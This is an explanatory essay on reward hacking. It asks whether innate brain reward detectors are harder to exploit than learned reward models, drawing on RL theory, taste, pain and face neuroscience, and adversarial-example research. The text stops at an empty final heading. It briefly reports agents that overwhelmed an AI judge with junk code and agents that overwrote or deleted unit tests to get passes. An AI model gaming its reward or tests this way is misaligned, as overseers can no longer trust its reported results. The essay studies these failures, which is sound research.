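# Are simple innate reward detectors harder to exploit than learned reward models?

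## What does it mean to exploit a reward source?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. A learner acts, receives a numerical reward that rates the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward. Psychologists used the term for animals long before computer scientists applied it to machines, and many researchers think brains learn partly in this way, though they disagree about how literally to take the comparison. In an animal, part of the reward signal comes from innate circuits that respond to sensations such as sweetness, pain or the sight of a face. In an AI system, the reward often comes from a second neural network that scores the text the first one produces.

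Any reward source can give reward for the wrong thing. For example, researchers have repeatedly found gibberish that gets high scores from learned reward models, the networks used to score the outputs of AI systems. The brain's simpler innate detectors may be harder to exploit because they respond to very few features of their input, which leaves little to manipulate.

### How a reward signal trains a policy

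A learner's policy is the part that chooses its actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat to illustrate how a learner improves its policy. The thermostat must keep a room at 70°F. At each step it measures the temperature and switches the heater on or off, earning a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many attempts, turning the heater on when the room is cold earns more reward, so the policy learns to do that.

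For a language model the action is usually a whole answer, and a single number covers all of it. The basic change to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $a$ to prompt $s$, and the gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. $\Psi$ measures how good the answer was, typically as its reward minus some average. A positive $\Psi$ makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The answer's quality enters the formula only through $\Psi$, so merits and flaws that don't change the reward don't affect training.

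Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, shows how much that number affects what a program learns in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so training makes it better at winning. Swapping the two signs would be a tiny change to the code, but the same training would then make it better at losing.

### Four sources of reward

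An innate detector is a genetically specified circuit that responds to particular sensory signals without having to learn them. Byrnes places the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures beneath the cortex. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives the example of the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system that detects cues for motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene.

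A rule-based verifier is a fixed program that grants reward when an answer passes a stated test. It might run code against unit tests, which are small checks that the code does what it should. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used such a verifier as their standard of correctness for maths problems. It compares the last boxed answer in the model's response with the reference answer. They checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with the verifier on 195. The other five were correct answers that the verifier rejected because the model had not boxed them.

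Many tasks have no such test. For those, developers often use an AI judge, a language model that grades answers in words or with a verdict. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions for one. The judge receives a question and two answers, with instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore the answers' length and order, and finish by choosing one answer or declaring a tie.

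The remaining source is the learned reward model, a neural network that developers train on human or AI judgements until it can score any answer by itself.

### How a reward model gets its scores

People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 7.3 and fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer. The standard method therefore starts from pairs. It borrows the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of contests, in which every item has a hidden strength and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is a score, gives the usual formula for two answers $A$ and $B$ to a prompt $x$:

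$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the pairs. This raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

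*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted preference. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction the same. Adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the fit either, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. So a score has no natural zero and no fixed meaning such as "acceptable".

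The network still gives a score to every possible text. To build it, developers take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small linear layer. The model turns a text into a long list of numbers, its final hidden state, and the linear layer adds these up with fixed weights to give the score. This works for any string of characters, and the network has no separate output to signal that a text is unlike anything in the training data. The training loss constrains scores only on the pairs in the dataset, so the network has to extrapolate everywhere else. It often does this well enough to be useful, but a policy in training keeps writing new text and drifts towards text that scores highly.

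A rule-based verifier also returns a result for any text, but its default is zero, so a response without a boxed answer earns nothing, however strange it is. Many innate detectors plausibly also give no reward until their particular signal arrives. This default may matter as much as simplicity, and the two are easy to confuse.

### Two kinds of exploit

An exploit is an input or action that earns high reward without the thing the reward was meant to track. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a program that earns points for passing unit tests and can get them by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. He treats "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "Goodhart's law" as near-synonyms for this sort of failure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives a formal version, in which the reward used in training, called the proxy, can be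 exploited if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. The definition does not cover whether a learner would actually move from the better policy to the worse one.

The argument about simple detectors depends on distinguishing two forms of exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) comes close to this distinction when it describes reward hacking as exploiting "omissions or artifacts".

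A reward source has a blind spot when its input omits information it needs. A candle held under the thermostat's sensor will make it register 70°F in a freezing room. The reading is the same whether the whole room is warm or only the sensor is, so no processing of that reading could distinguish the two. In a more worrying example from Byrnes, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can't respond to an undetected lie. Innate detectors have the same problem. In another of his examples, the genome can build a circuit that responds to a big spider in view, but it has no direct way to detect one that the animal merely knows is nearby.

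An adversarial input is an input found by search that makes a detector err, even though the detector is usually accurate. For example, a phone app might name birds correctly on nearly every walk but label a carefully chosen patch of coloured static a kingfisher. The static's pixels differ from those of any kingfisher, so the app had the information it needed but computed the wrong answer from it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the worry that developers think they have trained a machine to recognise birds, when it has learned a "squiggly" set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds.

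Suppose a detector receives a reading $\phi(x)$ of a situation $x$ and computes a reward $f(\phi(x))$. A blind spot is a pair of situations that differ in real value but produce the same reading, $\phi(x) = \phi(x')$. An adversarial input is one where the reading preserves the difference but $f$ assigns the wrong reward. Fixing a blind spot requires a new sensor, while fixing an adversarial input requires a better $f$. Adding a sensor makes adversarial inputs harder to prevent, because $f$ can then err in more ways.

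### Who finds the exploit

Often the learner itself exploits the reward source, with no intention to cheat. Lyu and colleagues note that when a policy is trained against an AI judge, training can reinforce a trick only if the policy happens to produce it and the judge happens to reward it. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test suite for AI agents, reports a case of this. The reward came from a checking system that included an AI judge, and the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led to false approvals. The junk code was plainly visible, so this was an adversarial input in the sense above. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped it.

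Learners also exploit rule-based verifiers. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists agents that overwrote unit tests, deleted the lines that check results, or ended a program early to get a pass. These are mostly blind spots, because the verifier registers a pass but has no information about how the agent got it.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI rated several training methods for this danger. It rated systems trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as having a medium ability to exploit that model and a high incentive to do so. It rated the incentive as low for systems that learn by imitating examples. FAR AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but the difference in incentives follows from the update formula, because reinforcement learning reinforces high-scoring behaviour regardless of how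 the policy achieved the score.

An outside party can also create an exploit. For example, a manufacturer exploits a drinker's sense of taste by adding a calorie-free sweetener to the drink. On a larger scale, *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) examines how systems that control when people receive rewards can covertly steer their choices.

A learner in training gets thousands of scored attempts, but only at things its policy might produce. An outsider may get few attempts and seldom sees the reward signal, but can design an object that the learner would never have found. A detector's attack surface, meaning all the exploits that a given searcher could reach, therefore depends on the searcher as well as the detector. If a taste receptor withstands a hungry animal better than a reward model withstands a week of automated search, that would be weak evidence that the receptor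 is harder to exploit, because the searchers differ.

### The argument in premises

The case for simple detectors tends to appear in fragments, and the following is a reconstruction of it.

1. Innate detectors read few, coarse signals.
2. A source that reads fewer inputs leaves fewer ways to raise its score falsely.
3. A source with less capacity, meaning one that can compute only simpler functions, has fewer unintended responses.
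4. So innate detectors, and artificial reward sources built like them, are harder to exploit than learned reward models.

Premise 1 has the most direct support. The Asterisk essay describes the brain's "steering subsystem", Byrnes's term for the hypothalamus, brainstem and some neighbouring regions, as mostly hardwired and barely able to learn. A contributor to the online discussion *Human preferences as RL critic values* suggests that evolution relies on hardwired inputs to reward because it has a low "information budget". However, the essay also says that the brain's reward signals are not simple functions of external conditions. In Byrnes's theory, they draw on learned circuits that link old instincts to new concepts such as "colleague". If he is right, premise 1 may be true of a single innate detector but not of the reward system it belongs to.

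Premise 2 rests on counting possible inputs. Ten on-off signals allow 1,024 readings, few enough for an engineer to check every one. A text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about $10^{470}$. But the world is equally varied in both cases, so each of the 1,024 readings has to stand for a vast number of different situations, some of them worthless. Reducing the number of possible inputs leaves fewer places where an adversarial input could go unnoticed, but it also leaves more situations that the detector can't tell apart. Whether there are fewer ways to cheat overall depends on which of these inputs and situations a searcher can reach.

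Premise 3 applies to innate detectors only if we also assume that they have low capacity, which does not follow from their reading few signals. The premise is also less obvious than it looks, because spare capacity lets a network learn unwanted responses but also lets it fit the intended boundary more closely.

Byrnes does not draw this conclusion. He argues that a reward function that depends only on visible behaviour will teach a capable AI to misbehave out of sight, and he thinks human social drives work differently because their inputs include some of the learner's own thoughts. This is an argument for a different kind of input, and arguably for more input. The closest claim comes from a reader who commented on *Reward Function Design* that reward hacking becomes trivial to prevent when the reward function is very simple to verify. But the commenter was thinking of a formula for making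 AI systems risk-averse, and a function that is simple to verify can still read many inputs.

People often call a detector "simple" without distinguishing its input dimension, the number of separate quantities it reads, from its capacity. A program that averages the brightness of a million pixels has a very large input dimension and almost no capacity, while a billion-parameter network that reads only temperature and humidity has a large capacity and just two inputs. The maths checker of Lyu and colleagues receives a whole page of working but uses only one boxed number, so it passes a wrong derivation that reaches the right number. Learned reward models have both a large input dimension and a large capacity. They accept any text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* puts their size at 350 million to 70 billion parameters. If innate detectors are small in both respects, comparing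 them with learned reward models is not enough to show which property makes the difference, or whether either does.

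## How much do innate reward circuits read?

Premise 1 is that innate detectors read few, coarse signals. For taste, pain and faces, researchers have traced much of the path from the sense organ to the animal's response, so we can check how much information each circuit receives.

### Taste

The human mouth and throat contain about 5,000 taste buds, each a cluster of roughly 100 cells. Behrens and Schaefer (2025), in *Bitter taste receptors*, explain that each detecting cell specialises in one of the five basic tastes: sweet, umami (savoury), bitter, sour or salty. These many cells therefore take only a few kinds of measurement, repeated across the tongue.

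People detect sweetness with a single receptor, which consists of two proteins, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3, joined on the surface of the cell. *The structure of human sweetness* (2025) describes the receptor's three-dimensional structure and attributes all human responses to sweet compounds to this receptor. Cornut, Belloir and colleagues (2026) write in *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* that cultured cells made to produce both proteins detected every substance that people find sweet, including sugars, some amino acids, a few plant proteins and artificial sweeteners. These substances attach to different parts of the receptor, but the cell sends the same kind of signal in each case.

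Bitterness involves more receptors, about 26 in people, though the exact number varies because some people carry versions that don't work. Behrens and Schaefer cite a database of about 2,400 bitter compounds, of which researchers have matched about 800 to at least one receptor. Some receptors have only a few known triggers, while TAS2R14 has 385. *Physiological activation of human and mouse bitter taste receptors by bile acids* notes that three broadly tuned receptors together detect more than half of the bitter substances tested. A single bitter-sensing cell can carry several kinds of receptor, so its output doesn't show which one responded.

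Compounds as chemically different as caffeine, strychnine and magnesium sulfate all taste bitter, and chemists have found few features that predict whether a new compound will. A taste receptor passes on very little information, but the boundary between what triggers it and what doesn't can still be irregular, like the "squiggly" boundaries of the image classifiers described earlier.

The taste cells that detect sweet, umami and bitter mostly use the same internal machinery. When a molecule binds to the receptor, it activates a G protein, a molecular switch inside the cell. This releases calcium, which opens channels in the cell's membrane and changes the cell's voltage. The cell then releases ATP, which stimulates the nearby nerve fibre. These later steps are the same for sugar and strychnine, so the brain has to tell the two apart by which cells are active.

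Researchers tested this by changing the receptors in mouse taste cells. When they put a bitter receptor into sweet-sensing cells, the mice became strongly attracted to the bitter compounds that activate it. Mice with the same receptor in bitter-sensing cells avoided those compounds. The researchers also put a modified opioid receptor, which normally has no role in taste, into sweet-sensing cells, and the mice sought out the synthetic drug that activates it. Mice given the human form of TAS1R2 acquired human-like sweet preferences.

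These experiments changed the reading $\phi$ but not the reward function $f$. The mice treated anything that activated a sweet cell as sweet. This fits *The receptors and cells for mammalian taste* (2006), which describes taste cells as dedicated sensors wired to fixed responses. Behrens and Schaefer report that most researchers now accept this as at least the main arrangement, though they also mention recent evidence that some cells respond to sweet, umami and bitter alike.

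However, the reward for eating depends on more than these cells. Mice that lack either half of the sweet receptor show no preference for artificial sweeteners. But as *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* describes, they still prefer sucrose and glucose in tests lasting 24 or 48 hours, particularly at high concentrations. Their preference is weaker than that of normal mice. Tests this long give them time to associate the drink's smell, texture or effects in the gut with its calories. Cornut and colleagues add that mice probably have another way of detecting glucose, since those without the receptor keep part of their response to it.

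The reward from food also depends on the body's needs. Sugar is more rewarding to a hungry animal, and rats short of sodium will drink salt solutions they would normally reject as too strong. So even for food, the reward function combines taste with signals from the gut and the blood, though these are still few inputs compared with everything one could measure about a meal.

### Pain

Pain usually starts at nociceptors, nerve cells with endings in the skin and other tissues that respond to actual or threatened damage. Many of their detectors are ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms into the cell when they open. The best known is TRPV1, which opens at about 43°C, close to the temperature at which heat begins to hurt. It also opens in response to acid and to capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers hot.

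Other channels respond to other chemical signs of possible injury. Acid-sensing ion channels open after smaller rises in acidity, such as those in inflamed tissue or muscle that is short of oxygen. TRPA1 responds to irritants such as mustard oil and to reactive chemicals that the body produces when tissue is injured. Damaged cells also leak ATP, which opens P2X3 channels on nearby nociceptors.

Even the simple detector for painful heat has some redundancy, which doesn't show up in a count of the quantities it measures. In 2018, Vandewauw and colleagues bred mice without three heat-sensitive channels, TRPV1, TRPM3 and TRPA1. Unlike normal mice, these mice did not withdraw quickly from painful heat, though they still reacted to cold and pressure. Mice with any one of the three channels still withdrew from heat.

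A nociceptor also combines its inputs. Chemicals released during inflammation make TRPV1 open at a lower temperature, which is why a warm shower can hurt sunburned skin. The nerve's firing rate then reflects heat, acidity and inflammation without distinguishing between them. The pain system also has no early detector for some kinds of damage. For example, people feel nothing at the moment they receive a dangerous dose of X-rays.

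Premise 1 is broadly right about pain, although the pain system as a whole carries more than a few numbers because it also registers where the damage is. The location matters a great deal for protecting a wound, but probably less for how bad the pain feels.

### Faces

Detecting a face is harder than detecting heat because no single point in an image is enough to identify a face. In 1991 Mark Johnson and colleagues tested babies within about an hour of birth. They slowly moved a head-shaped board across each baby's field of view and measured how far the baby turned to follow it. Babies turned further when the board showed a simple drawing of a face than when it showed the same features scrambled. Johnson proposed that a crude innate detector in the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain, responds to something like three dark blobs in an inverted triangle.

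Later experiments support a coarse detector, but their results suggest different triggers. In 2005 Teresa Farroni and colleagues found that newborns preferred upright face-like patterns when the features were darker than the background, as eyes and mouths usually are, but not when the contrast was reversed. Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the top half, including some that don't look like faces. Newborns may therefore be drawn to faces by a general preference for top-heavy patterns.

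In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of the superior colliculus while monkeys compared photographs of faces, line drawings of faces, three dark blobs on a bright oval, eye-like patterns and simple shapes. Of these neurons, 216 (about 36%) responded to the images, and the three-blob patterns produced the fastest responses. Removing fine detail from the images did not change the responses, as expected of a detector that works at low resolution.

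In 2020 some of the same researchers found that activity across these neurons could distinguish face-like line drawings from other patterns within 50 milliseconds. But the neurons also favoured face-like patterns that were upside down or had reversed contrast, so they don't match the newborns' preferences exactly. The response is fast and coarse, but because the monkeys in these studies had seen many faces before the recordings began, the results don't show how much of it is innate.

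A 2024 study by Gongchen Yu and colleagues is evidence that the superior colliculus does not detect faces on its own. In macaques, its neurons responded more strongly to faces within about 40 milliseconds of an image appearing, well before the specialised face areas of the cortex respond. Activity across the neurons distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy. But when the researchers temporarily switched off the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay from the eye to the visual cortex, visual responses in the superior colliculus almost disappeared, including those to faces, even though it also has a direct connection from the eye.

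The researchers concluded that the fast response depends on signals that pass through early visual cortex, the first cortical areas to process an image. This conflicts with Byrnes's argument that an innate detector should get its visual information without going through the cortex, because the genome doesn't determine in advance what a given cortical neuron will come to represent. But an innate circuit might be able to rely on early visual cortex, because neurons there respond to simple features, such as edges at particular places, and are laid out in roughly the same map in every animal. The 2024 experiment also didn't test newborns, whose cortex is immature and who may depend more on the direct connection.

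Whichever route the signal takes, a face detector reads much more than a taste cell does. Even if it used only a 10-by-10 grid of light or dark squares, there would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible images. The detector's capacity does seem small, though, because it may do little more than compare the image with a crude template. The face detector is therefore coarse but has many possible inputs, whereas Premise 1 treats "few" and "coarse" as though they went together.

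### Which of these circuits deliver reward?

A circuit can respond to a stimulus without rewarding or punishing the animal. For example, pulling your hand off a hot stove is a spinal reflex that would work even if you learned nothing from the burn. To show that a circuit delivers reward or punishment, researchers need evidence that it changes what the animal does later, or that the animal will work to turn it on or off.

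Taste passes this test. Its signals travel to the brainstem, and in rodents one branch continues to the amygdala and hypothalamus while another reaches the cortex through the thalamus. *Sugars, Sweet Taste Receptors, and Brain Responses* describes an experiment in which researchers used light to activate the "sweet" area of the cortex in mice whenever they entered one of two chambers. The mice came to prefer that chamber, although it contained nothing sweet. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* describes a related experiment in which mice licked plain water more when researchers activated the connection from the sweet area to one part of the amygdala, and less when they activated the connection from the bitter area to a different part.

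These experiments stimulated the cortex, so by themselves they don't show that the value of sweetness is innate. Better evidence comes from rats whose brainstem had been disconnected from the forebrain. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren showed that such rats still swallow sweet liquids and gape at bitter ones, much as normal rats do. The brainstem can evidently tell good tastes from bad without the cortex, though forming a lasting preference takes more of the brain.

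A small group of cells can also supply the part of pain that drives learning. In 2015 Sung Han and colleagues studied neurons in the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay that carries pain signals to the amygdala. Activating these neurons with light made mice behave defensively and left them with a lasting memory of the threat. When the researchers silenced the neurons, mice no longer formed such memories from real pain.

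The evidence on faces is mostly about attention. Johnson's babies turned to follow a pattern, and the monkey recordings measured how neurons responded to images. Neither shows that seeing three blobs is rewarding. Byrnes points out that the superior colliculus connects to the midbrain's dopamine neurons, which are closely involved in reward, and he thinks it contributes to how good or bad a sight feels. That is plausible, but the connection's existence doesn't show that it carries the face signal.

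Byrnes makes a similar distinction about snakes. He thinks monkeys are probably born with a tendency to become alert when they see something slithering, and that experience often turns this alertness into fear. Such an attention circuit influences what the animal learns about, while other signals determine whether the animal learns to like or avoid what it noticed. Taste and pain are therefore much better examples than faces for the comparison with reward models.

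### A short program or thousands of cell types?

The reward function as a whole is harder to measure than one detector. Byrnes has estimated that the innate part of it in humans would take dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a computer program). He thinks an adult's preferences, by contrast, contain at least millions of bits of information, most of it learned. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) calls the regions that produce reward signals a "high-dimensional" reward function, which sounds like the opposite of Byrnes's estimate.

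Both views divide the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, a division Chen and Macosko credit to Byrnes. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, builds a model of the world and learns skills during the animal's lifetime. The steering subsystem supplies innate drives and reflexes. In this picture, the steering subsystem makes hunger unpleasant, and the learning subsystem learns how to open the fridge.

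Chen and Macosko's evidence comes from atlases of the mouse brain. Researchers made these atlases by measuring which genes were active in millions of individual cells and grouping similar cells into types, which produced thousands of types of neuron. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types.

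Chen and Macosko summarise the difference between the learning and steering subsystems with a power law, in which the number of cell types in a region grows as $N^b$, where $N$ is its number of neurons. They estimate that $b$ is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. A region with twice as many neurons would have about 23% more types if $b$ were 0.3, and about 130% more if $b$ were 1.2. They infer that the learning subsystem grows by copying a few standard parts, while the steering subsystem grows by adding specialised ones.

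They compare the steering subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that handles tax codes and other rules with many special cases. No general principle generates all the rules, so someone has to write each one separately. Researchers have linked particular groups of cells in rodents to thirst, itch, nausea, the urge to breathe and the experience of social isolation, which supports the idea that the brain has many separate drives.

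However, the number of cell types is a poor measure of how much the reward function reads. Many of these cells do other jobs. One of Chen and Macosko's examples is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit coordinates dozens of muscles while taking account of breathing and what is in the mouth. That requires a lot of specialised machinery, but it doesn't compute reward. A single line of pseudocode, such as "if hungry and tasting sugar, give reward", might also need several types of cell to carry it out. So the estimates of hundreds of lines and thousands of cell types could both be roughly right.

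It would still be wrong to conclude that the whole reward function is narrow because each of its detectors is. A simple way to write the total reward is

$$R(x) = \sum_k w_k \, f_k(\phi_k(x))$$

where detector $k$ takes its own reading $\phi_k(x)$ of the situation, computes a response $f_k$, and contributes to the total with weight $w_k$. Suppose there are 20 detectors and each reads ten on-off signals that no other detector reads. Together they read 200 signals, which allows $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$, combinations. That is a broad reward function made entirely of narrow parts.

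It is also much easier to check than a single network with 200 inputs. Each detector has only 1,024 possible readings, so an engineer could test all 20 detectors with 20,480 readings. Because the detectors' contributions add up, the engineer would then know the reward for every combination. A network that mixed all 200 inputs could respond to a strange combination in a way that no one could predict by testing its parts.

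But real drives interact. Hunger changes the value of sweetness, and fear can suppress hunger. Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as an arbiter between competing drives, and note that the strength of these drives changes with puberty, body fat and social rank. Each interaction adds combinations to check. If most interactions involve only two or three drives, the total would still be far below $10^{60}$, but nobody has mapped enough of them to know whether they do.

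The sum also has a disadvantage, because a searcher can get a high total by fooling just one detector with a large enough weight, unless another detector lowers the total substantially. Adding drives therefore gives the searcher more targets as well as more potential penalties. Whether the sum is harder to exploit than a learned reward model depends on which effect is larger, and the number of detectors isn't enough to determine that.

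### Rewards from thoughts

The detectors so far have all read something from the body or the outside world, but Byrnes thinks some innate circuits also read the output of learned ones. In *Social drives 1*, he points out that people can get a reward just by thinking. For example, you might realise an hour after a conversation that a confusing remark was a compliment, and feel pleased at that moment. You might also feel good on hearing that a friend far away is happy. Neither case involves a face or voice that an innate detector could respond to.

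He uses the hidden spider from the previous section to explain why this needs a special mechanism. An animal punished for having a spider in view might at first also avoid a hidden one, because the two situations are similar. But if closing its eyes always ended the punishment, it would soon learn that hidden spiders are fine. Ordinary learning from reward would gradually remove the generalisation that keeps the animal safe.

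Byrnes's solution is to put some of the generalisation before the reward signal. It works roughly as follows:

1. An innate circuit responds when a spider is in view.
2. A learned predictor, which receives signals from across the learning subsystem, trains itself to anticipate this response.
3. The predictor comes to rely on whatever neurons represent the idea of a spider, so it also becomes active when the animal merely thinks that one is nearby.
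4. The innate circuit takes the predictor's output as one of its inputs, and produces a real punishment.

The same process could make a thought about an absent friend rewarding. The innate circuit would first respond to the friend's presence, and a predictor would learn which thoughts go with that response. Byrnes calls these predictors "Thought Assessors" and, according to Asterisk, suggests that the brain may have hundreds to thousands of them. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another fleeing.

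Most reinforcement learning programs use predictions differently. They often learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. If the estimate is too high, less reward arrives than predicted, and the program lowers the estimate. In Byrnes's scheme, the prediction can affect the reward itself, so there may be no shortfall in reward to correct a wrong prediction. He proposes that the steering subsystem overrides a predictor when it has good evidence of its own, and otherwise often accepts the prediction.

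The evidence for this scheme is indirect. In an example from Asterisk, young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise copying it. Their dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the memorised song, and these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. This shows that a reward signal can depend on something the animal has learned and on its social situation, but not that human social rewards work as Byrnes proposes. Asterisk supports the theory but describes it as "far from validated in its details".

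If Byrnes is right, premise 1 fails for much of human social life. The innate circuit may still receive only a few signals, but some of them summarise the activity of a large learned network, so almost anything a person can think about could affect the reward. That network could also make mistakes, including the misplaced sympathy people sometimes feel for objects. It would do much the same job as a learned reward model, except that it would keep learning throughout life and the innate circuits would sometimes correct it.

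This also changes what can count as evidence for the argument. If people are hard to fool about friendship, that might be because their social rewards draw on everything they know about their friends, which would count in favour of a large learned model with good information. Cases like bitter taste and burning heat can test whether simple detectors are harder to exploit, because the path from receptor to reward is short and researchers know most of what it reads.

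## Does reading more inputs make a detector easier to fool?

Premise 2 is that a source with fewer inputs leaves fewer ways to raise its score falsely. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because experimenters can change the number of pixels without changing the picture. In these studies, an attacker usually starts from a real image and makes a change too small for people to notice. Someone exploiting a reward model doesn't need to hide the change, but this restriction lets researchers measure how much change an attack needs.

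### Many small changes add up

The simplest detector multiplies each input $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may shift every input by at most $e$. The best attack raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so that every shift increases the score. The total increase, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show, is

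$$e \sum_i |w_i|$$

To compare a detector with 10 inputs and one with 10,000 fairly, we need their scores to vary equally on ordinary inputs. Suppose the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each of the $n$ weights has size $1/\sqrt{n}$. The score then also has a standard deviation of 1 for any $n$. Now suppose the attacker shifts each input by 0.1.

With 10 inputs, each weight is about 0.32 and the weights sum to 3.2, so the attack moves the score by 0.32 standard deviations. With 10,000 inputs, each weight is only 0.01, but they sum to 100, so the attack moves the score by 10 standard deviations, far outside the detector's ordinary range. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, moving the score by about 0.1 standard deviations in both cases, so the extra inputs make a difference only when someone chooses the direction of each shift.

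In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. They tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 784 pixels. It normally misclassified 1.6% of the digits. When they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction that hurt the classifier most, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered this much.

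The example above assumes that the inputs vary independently. Suppose instead that the 10,000 inputs are 1,000 copies of each of ten signals. The copies rise and fall together, so the weights must be much smaller to keep the score's spread at 1, and the attack moves the score by 0.32 again. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found much the same with images. They enlarged pictures of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took almost the same change per pixel at both sizes, although the larger pictures had about fifty times as many pixels.

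The attacker also has to control the inputs. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a large image classifier by changing only a random selection of its inputs. The success rate depended on $e$, the change allowed in each input, multiplied by the share of inputs they could change, so an attacker with a tenth of the inputs needed about ten times the change in each. A detector can therefore gain some protection from inputs the attacker can't reach. For example, the reward for food depends partly on signals from the gut and blood, which a sweetener on the tongue doesn't directly control.

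### From one neuron to a whole network

Goodfellow and colleagues kept the typical weight fixed as they added inputs, so the attack's effect grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues pointed out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) that a neuron with more inputs normally has smaller weights. Before training, programmers set the weights at random, with a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs, so that the neuron's output has the same spread regardless of $d$. The attack then adds up $d$ shifts, each multiplied by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its effect is proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, as in the example above.

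They proved that the same rule holds for many deep networks at initialization, meaning before any training. It covers fully connected networks and convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across an image, and the arrangement of layers makes almost no difference. The result concerns "first-order" vulnerability, which treats the network as a straight-line function close to each image. It also requires the following assumptions:

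- The weights have an average of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated.
- Each neuron inside the network blocks half of its signals, regardless of the weights.

Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images did not depend on size, but vulnerability still grew with $\sqrt{d}$. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the smallest, so the rule predicts an eightfold increase in an attack's effect.

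This seems to conflict with Tanay and Griffin's result, since copied pixels add no information. A network could average the copies and be no easier to fool than one that reads the original image. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) that enlarging images this way doesn't change how robust the best possible classifier could be, once the attack size is scaled to match. But ordinary training does little to make a deep network average the copies, because they never differ in the training images.

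Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) developed this explanation mathematically in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, but the researchers estimate that they vary locally in only about 9 to 32 independent ways. Training teaches the network how to respond to those variations. The network also keeps weights in the remaining directions, which barely affect its accuracy on ordinary images but let an attacker fool it by changing an image in those directions. For two-layer networks and a simplified model of the data, Haldar and colleagues proved that a wider gap between the two numbers allows a smaller change to fool the network.

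If unused directions are the problem, training can address them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, weakened the effect of image size and eventually removed it. Accuracy began to fall at about the point where the effect disappeared.

They also tried the remedy that premise 2 suggests, discarding inputs. Using about 80,000 photographs in 12 categories, they compared adversarial training on 256×256-pixel images with the same training on shrunken versions. The full-size images gave much better combinations of accuracy and robustness. Unlike copied pixels, the additional pixels in a real photograph contain information that a well-trained network can use to resist an attack.

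### The argument from geometry

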